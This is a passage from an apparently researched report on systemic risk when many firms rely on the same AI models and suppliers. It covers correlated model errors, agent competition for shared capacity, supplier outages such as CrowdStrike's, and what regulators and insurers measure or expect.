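Deliberate attacks can create a threshold in the number of firms. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, systemic risk rises with the number of agents if an attacker's reward grows with that number but the cost of an attack does not. For example, if finding a flaw in an AI model costs $1 million and each firm using that model is worth $2,000 to the attacker, an attack becomes profitable above 500 firms. The attacker could be one person or one agent, so this threshold is not a critical size for a group of agents.

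### What would have to be measured for AI agents

Nagaraj and Lee use illustrative numbers and say that the central open problem is fitting their model to real deployments. The other models were not designed for AI agents, so applying them to agents would require new data.

| Model | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Gai and Kapadia | Which firms depend on one another's agents, and how large a loss each firm can absorb |
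| Acemoglu and colleagues | The largest plausible loss, the spare cash or staff in the whole network, and how firms pass on losses |
| Elliott and colleagues | The number of essential inputs, suppliers for each input and steps in the chain, how often links work, and which suppliers share a model |
| Common shock | How many firms rely on each model, how often it fails, and how often its failure stops a firm from operating |

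The bank models need particular care when applied to AI agents, because an error often can't be divided the way a financial loss can. If a bank is 7 short, its nine creditors share the loss, but if an agent sends nine customers the wrong price list, each of them receives the whole error. Extra links would then spread the harm to more customers without reducing it for any of them, so dense networks would lose their protective effect. Customers could regain some protection by comparing the list with other sources that don't repeat the same error.

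Researchers would also have to distinguish a model's errors from the failures of firms that use it. Two models may often give the same wrong answers, but a firm can have a person check the answers or switch to another system. Researchers therefore cannot use the correlation between models' answers as ρ in the formula for failing firms.

Firms could measure some of these quantities in drills. A firm could switch off its main model for an hour and record which jobs stop, how long its staff can do them by hand, and which customers notice. If a group of trading partners held their drills on different days, they would learn how a failure at one firm affects the others. If they then all switched off the same model at once, they would find out whether their backup plans rely on the same second provider and whether that provider can serve them all.

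## Evidence on AI failures that hit many businesses at once

Drills like these would give the best evidence. For now, the evidence comes from tests of separate models, simulations, past failures at technology suppliers, and the published positions of regulators and insurers.

The evidence is thinnest for the idea that a group of agents could gain an ability that works against many firms, since the Hugging Face intrusion involved only one firm. Slashdot's *Bank of England Chief Warns New AI Models Threaten Global Financial Stability* (2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, warned G20 finance officials in August 2026 that advanced models could make cyberattacks faster, cheaper and easier to scale. But that warning applies as much to a single capable agent as to a thousand. Researchers have much more data on models that make the same mistakes and on suppliers that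 many firms share.

### How often two models give the same wrong answer

Firms that buy different models may still get the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models share errors, using two public collections of multiple-choice answers. In the first, which covers 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. In the second, which covers 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

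Buying models from different companies did little to reduce shared errors. Two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often than two from different companies, by about 2 percentage points in the first collection and 7 in the second. In the first collection, accuracy mattered more than which company made the model. According to the researchers' fitted formula, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average would give the same wrong answer 74% of the time when both err. Firms that all buy the best available models may therefore fail less often but be more likely to fail in the same way.

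Kim, Garg and colleagues also simulated how this could affect job applicants. Each firm used a language model to rank the same résumés and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When the firms used a variety of models, about 20% got none. If all the firms used the same model and job description, the figure would be 75%, because every firm would pick the same people. The firms made similar choices without exchanging messages, though some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable.

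Later tests also suggest that AI models tend to make the same mistakes. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered legal questions wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running on the same model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models estimated quantities, and the errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59. At that correlation, 30 answers from 30 models are equivalent to about 1.65 independent answers.

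*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an even higher correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. That figure probably overstates how much the models have in common, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome (0 or 1). Two forecasters who answer 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they shared no mistaken belief. Spiro also looked for signs that human forecasters had picked up the models' errors after ChatGPT appeared and found none, but the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated.

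Some pairs of models do err differently. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), eight models had an average correlation of 0.90 across 62 tasks, but the correlation between the two most accurate, Claude and Gemini, was only 0.12. This does not fit the finding that accurate models err more alike. With 62 tasks, though, the true correlation for that pair could be from about −0.13 to 0.36.

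### When every model is wrong

All the models in a test can fail together much more often than the average correlation between their errors suggests. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 480 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.46. A standard formula that assumes one shared cause predicts that all 15 would be wrong on 0.11% of the questions. They were all wrong on 16 of the 480, or 3.3%. On a harder test, the formula predicted one such question in 200, but there were actually six.

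Credit analysts had a similar problem with bundles of loans, where a correlation that fit ordinary losses greatly underestimated the chance of a very large one. Some of the 16 questions could also have had a wrong answer key, in which case the models would have been marked wrong together without actually failing.

### What difficulty explains

Two models can fail together just because some questions are hard. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy, so that two models always get them right, and each model has a 60% chance of getting each of the rest right. Both models score 80%. They are both wrong on 8% of the questions, compared with 4% if their errors were unrelated. This gives a correlation of 0.25, although neither model influences the other and they have no flaw in common.

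*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) adjusted the same two collections of answers for question difficulty. Much of the apparent excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. But the adjustment can hide real similarity. If researchers test only OpenAI models, a blind spot those models share looks like a set of hard questions. The excess agreement between the OpenAI models reappeared as the researchers added models from other companies. Jo, Garg and Raghavan also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of the questions can explain away any pattern of agreement.

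Firms can all get the same job wrong because they rely on the same flawed model or because the job is too hard for every model. Adding a second supplier can help when the flaw is in one model, but not when every model would fail at the job.

### Agents that compete for limited capacity

Agents can also harm one another by all trying to use the same resource at once. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, simulated seven agents that repeatedly decided whether to use a shared resource, such as charging points for electric vehicles. The resource had room for between one and six agents, and it overloaded if the number trying to use it exceeded its capacity. The agents did not know what that capacity was.

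In each round, a small language model read how many agents had tried recently and forecast how many would try next. A program turned the forecast into q, the probability that there would be enough room. Each agent also had a disposition p, between 0 and 1, which determined how far it followed the forecast. It tried to use the resource with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

An agent with p = 1 therefore followed the forecast, and one with p = 0 did the opposite.

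Johnson compared five kinds of population. In the simplest, every agent tried to use the resource with a fixed probability, equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents. The more sophisticated populations had different language models, learned from their scores by adjusting p, or formed factions with similar dispositions. With room for one agent, the most sophisticated population overloaded the resource in 91.5% of rounds, compared with about 26% expected under the simple rule. With room for five, the sophisticated agents almost never overloaded it, while the simple rule would do so in 36% of rounds.

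When the resource was scarce, diverse agents that learned did worse than the simple agents, and identical agents that learned did worst, because all seven could move together. Factions helped under scarcity by splitting the population into smaller blocs, usually of three, three and one, but did slight harm when the resource was plentiful.

In populations of 7, 11 and 15, the balance tipped when capacity was about half the number of agents, which the formula may explain. If all the agents receive the same forecast and their dispositions average one-half, their average chance of trying is also one-half, whatever the value of q. About half the agents therefore try in each round, and whether they fit depends on capacity per agent. Johnson's own explanation is that overload depends on whether whole factions fit. If factions grow in proportion to the population, this also makes the tipping point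 depend on capacity per agent.

The change is sharper in a larger population but happens at the same point. The table shows how often the resource would overload if each agent independently tried to use it with a probability of one-half.

| Agents | Room for two-sevenths of them | Room for five-sevenths of them |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 77% | 6% |
| 28 | 98% | 0.6% |
| 70 | practically 100% | 0.01% |

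A critical number of agents exists only if the capacity stays fixed while the population grows. That number would be about ten with five charging points and about a hundred with fifty.

Johnson concludes that a city with seven vehicles and two charging points should use identical, cheap software. That goes too far, because only the simple agents, not the sophisticated ones, had the right ratio built in. Telling all the agents the capacity might work better. The models were also tiny, with at most 410 million parameters, and a separate program created the factions. However, Johnson reports that much larger commercial models did worse than small ones in another experiment with the same game.

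Businesses could face this problem after an outage, when their agents all switch to the same backup service. The backup's spare capacity per agent would then matter more than the number of agents.

### One supplier's faulty update

The best historical measure of one supplier's reach is the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024, which did not involve an AI model's mistake. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent its customers a faulty update that made Windows computers crash. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1% of the total. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed procedures. Parametrix, which models technology losses for insurers, put the direct cost to the Fortune 500, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion and expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of that.

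A small share of machines caused this much damage because many of them did essential work at large organisations. Each machine failed after receiving the same file, and the crashes did not spread from one computer to another. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand.

According to CrowdStrike's analysis, the update called for a 21st input where the software supplied only 20, and the company's tests had not covered that case. Installing the update on one ordinary computer would have revealed the fault. Releasing it in stages would have limited the damage. If CrowdStrike had stopped after the first 1% of the affected machines, about 85,000 would have crashed.

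### Faults in AI services

Faults in AI services have also affected many customers. On 10 June 2025, a routine software update disconnected many of OpenAI's servers from its network. OpenAI reported that, at the worst point, about 35% of ChatGPT requests failed, as did about 25% of requests from software that other firms had built on its models.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes a fault that was harder to notice. In August 2025, the company began sending 0.8% of requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to the wrong kind of server, which made the answers worse. After a routine change, the share reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people who used Anthropic's coding agent during that period had at least one message misrouted. The company took weeks to find the cause, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes. Firms may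 go on using slightly worse answers because the fault is less obvious than a crash.

Customers who reached the same model through Amazon's cloud service had much less trouble, with at most 0.18% of requests going to the wrong servers. Firms that use the same model can therefore be exposed to different failures. A single fault can also affect firms that use different models. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, cut off many users of both ChatGPT and Claude, so a firm that kept one as a backup for the other could have lost both.

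OpenAI and Anthropic did not publish their customers' losses, so these cases show how far a fault can reach but not how much it harms businesses.

### A flaw in software behind most websites

Wide exposure does not always lead to wide damage. The programming language PHP runs on an estimated 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that security researchers had found in audits using OpenAI and Google models, The Next Web reported that month in *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. Word of the flaws leaked early. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026), many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit the flaws before the fixes were in place, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites.

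By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Some attacks may have gone unreported, since an intruder can stay hidden for months. Still, the case shows that a regulator can't estimate losses just by counting exposed firms, because attackers must also turn the flaw into a reliable method and use it before the firms install the fix. AI can speed up the work of both attackers and defenders, and here it helped defenders find the flaws. The precautions also disrupted services that had not been successfully attacked.

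### How many firms share a supplier

Finance has some of the best data on how many firms rely on the same AI providers. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, 76% of industry respondents used OpenAI's models, 57% used Google's and 35% used Anthropic's, so at least 33% used both OpenAI's and Google's. Using both gives a firm some protection, but only if it can move its work from one to the other. A bank that uses one model to write code and another to answer customers, and can't switch between them, has no backup for either task. The three largest cloud providers also served more than 80% of the industry, so different models may run in the same data centres.

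In Britain, a third of financial firms' uses of AI came from outside suppliers in 2024, up from 17% in 2022, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). The three largest suppliers accounted for 44% of the model providers that firms named. The 53% figure from the 2026 survey, in Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026), covers only the systems that matter most to firms, so the two surveys do not show a simple trend.

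### What regulators expect

The Bank of England warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) that trading firms with more advanced AI could take increasingly similar positions and then act alike under stress, which would amplify a shock. It also warned about reliance on a few AI suppliers. Its *Financial Stability Report*, published in November 2026, added that recent incidents had illustrated the difficulty of controlling "both individual agents and multi-agent dynamics", and that common technologies and providers were tying the financial system more closely together.

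These are judgements about what could happen. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee thinks the most important financial functions have made limited use of agents so far, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). In the 2026 survey, 46% of the firms that answered in full had agents that could act within set restrictions, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The committee also noted that agents could speed up deposit withdrawals even if each one worked as intended.

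Deputy governor Sarah Breeden told Parliament's Treasury Committee in April 2026 that the Bank of England was running scenarios and simulations to test AI risks to the financial system. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the work focuses on herding, in which traders copy one another or react alike. In Project Logos, the Bank's joint project with the Bank for International Settlements, AI agents act as portfolio managers in simulated markets. Researchers could separate the effects of size and similarity by varying the number of agents in those markets and, independently, how many of them run on the same model.

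The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, named dependence on a few suppliers and correlated market behaviour among the main AI risks in a 2024 report. It has since set out 12 practices for responsible adoption. Business Quarter mentions areas such as management oversight, testing and incident management, which a firm can handle alone. Work in these areas may do little about a risk that arises because many well-run firms have made the same choice.

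The first *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025), written by a panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, extends this point beyond finance. If organisations in critical sectors all rely on a few AI systems, a flaw in one system could disrupt many of them at once. The experts attributed this risk to market concentration, not to large groups of agents.

### What insurers have done

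Insurers have a financial interest in distinguishing separate losses from linked ones. In November 2025, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not a mistake by one AI provider that led to 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from cover. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three standard clauses that insurers can add to general liability policies. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. A lawyer who follows the market told Jergler that insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use these clauses, but that nobody yet knew how widely they would do so.

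Even with the three clauses, insurers would still carry the risk of an outage. A firm that loses income because its AI supplier fails would normally claim on a cyber or business-interruption policy, and many policies do not address AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a report that found most insurers silent on AI, which could lead to disputed claims. This silence can make accumulated losses harder to measure than an exclusion would, because an insurer may not know that a thousand of its customers depend on one model until they all claim.

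John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, has warned that broad AI exclusions in insurance policies could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). AI suppliers may not be able to cover the losses that insurers exclude. In its stock-market listing documents, Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the insurance industry's capacity (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in such documents, so the warning is not an estimate of how likely the incident is.

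### Whether group size adds a separate risk

A threshold in group size could be dangerous because tests on small groups might miss it. Suppose a thousand firms buy an agent product whose preference reverses at six agents, as one model's did in the naming game. If they all test it in groups of five and later expand to eight, the preference would reverse at every firm without having done so in any of their tests. The firms would share a flaw even though no agent communicates outside its own firm.

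No known business failure has followed this pattern. The reversal in the naming game concerned a choice between two words, and nobody has connected such a reversal to a loss at a company. CrowdStrike's update and the faults at OpenAI and Anthropic hit many customers through a shared supplier, with no group of agents involved. The models in the multiple-choice tests made the same mistakes without communicating with each other. Reliance on shared suppliers and the tendency of models to make the same mistakes are enough to explain the cases and measurements so far, and they are the better place for firms and regulators to start.

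Still, the record may understate the effect of size. A supplier outage is easy to notice, but an error that appears only in groups of more than six agents would look like any other error unless an investigator reran the job with fewer agents. Firms also have little experience with large groups of agents. The evidence justifies giving size a lower priority, but not leaving it out of tests, particularly since a firm can check for size effects by repeating its usual tests with the largest group it plans to use.

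### What firms and regulators could measure

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) defines two quantities that regulators could start with. Joint failure is the chance that two models are both wrong when at least one is. Error agreement is the chance that they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of jobs and both wrong on 6%. At least one is then wrong on 14%, so joint failure is 43%. If error agreement is 60%, there is a 26% chance that both give the same wrong answer when at least one errs. A firm that uses one model to check the other would be especially likely to miss these identical errors.

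The test jobs should come from real business, such as approving a payment or reading a contract, and regulators should also record how often all the models fail. They would need about 3,000 jobs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure of a kind that happens once in 1,000 jobs. They should publish results by difficulty and list the models they compared, because difficulty and the choice of models can both change the conclusion. Firms could then add how often their staff catch the error before it does damage.

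Suppliers could report how many customers receive an update in its first hour, how quickly they can withdraw it, and how long they take to notice worse answers. Firms need to know which cloud and network companies their backup supplier uses and how much spare capacity it has for all its customers together. They should also check what happens to work an agent leaves half-finished. The Dubai Financial Services Authority's *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026) treats completing such work and reconciling the results as part of recovery, since a payment an agent has sent but not recorded could otherwise go out twice.

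Insurers could ask each customer which AI services it could not operate without for a day, then add up the cover sold to customers that name the same service. A regulator could combine those totals across insurers without seeing any firm's prompts or data. Incident reports could include the number of linked agents, the model they ran on and whether the fault recurred with fewer agents. With enough of these reports, investigators could begin to separate failures that depend on group size from those that would have happened with a single agent.
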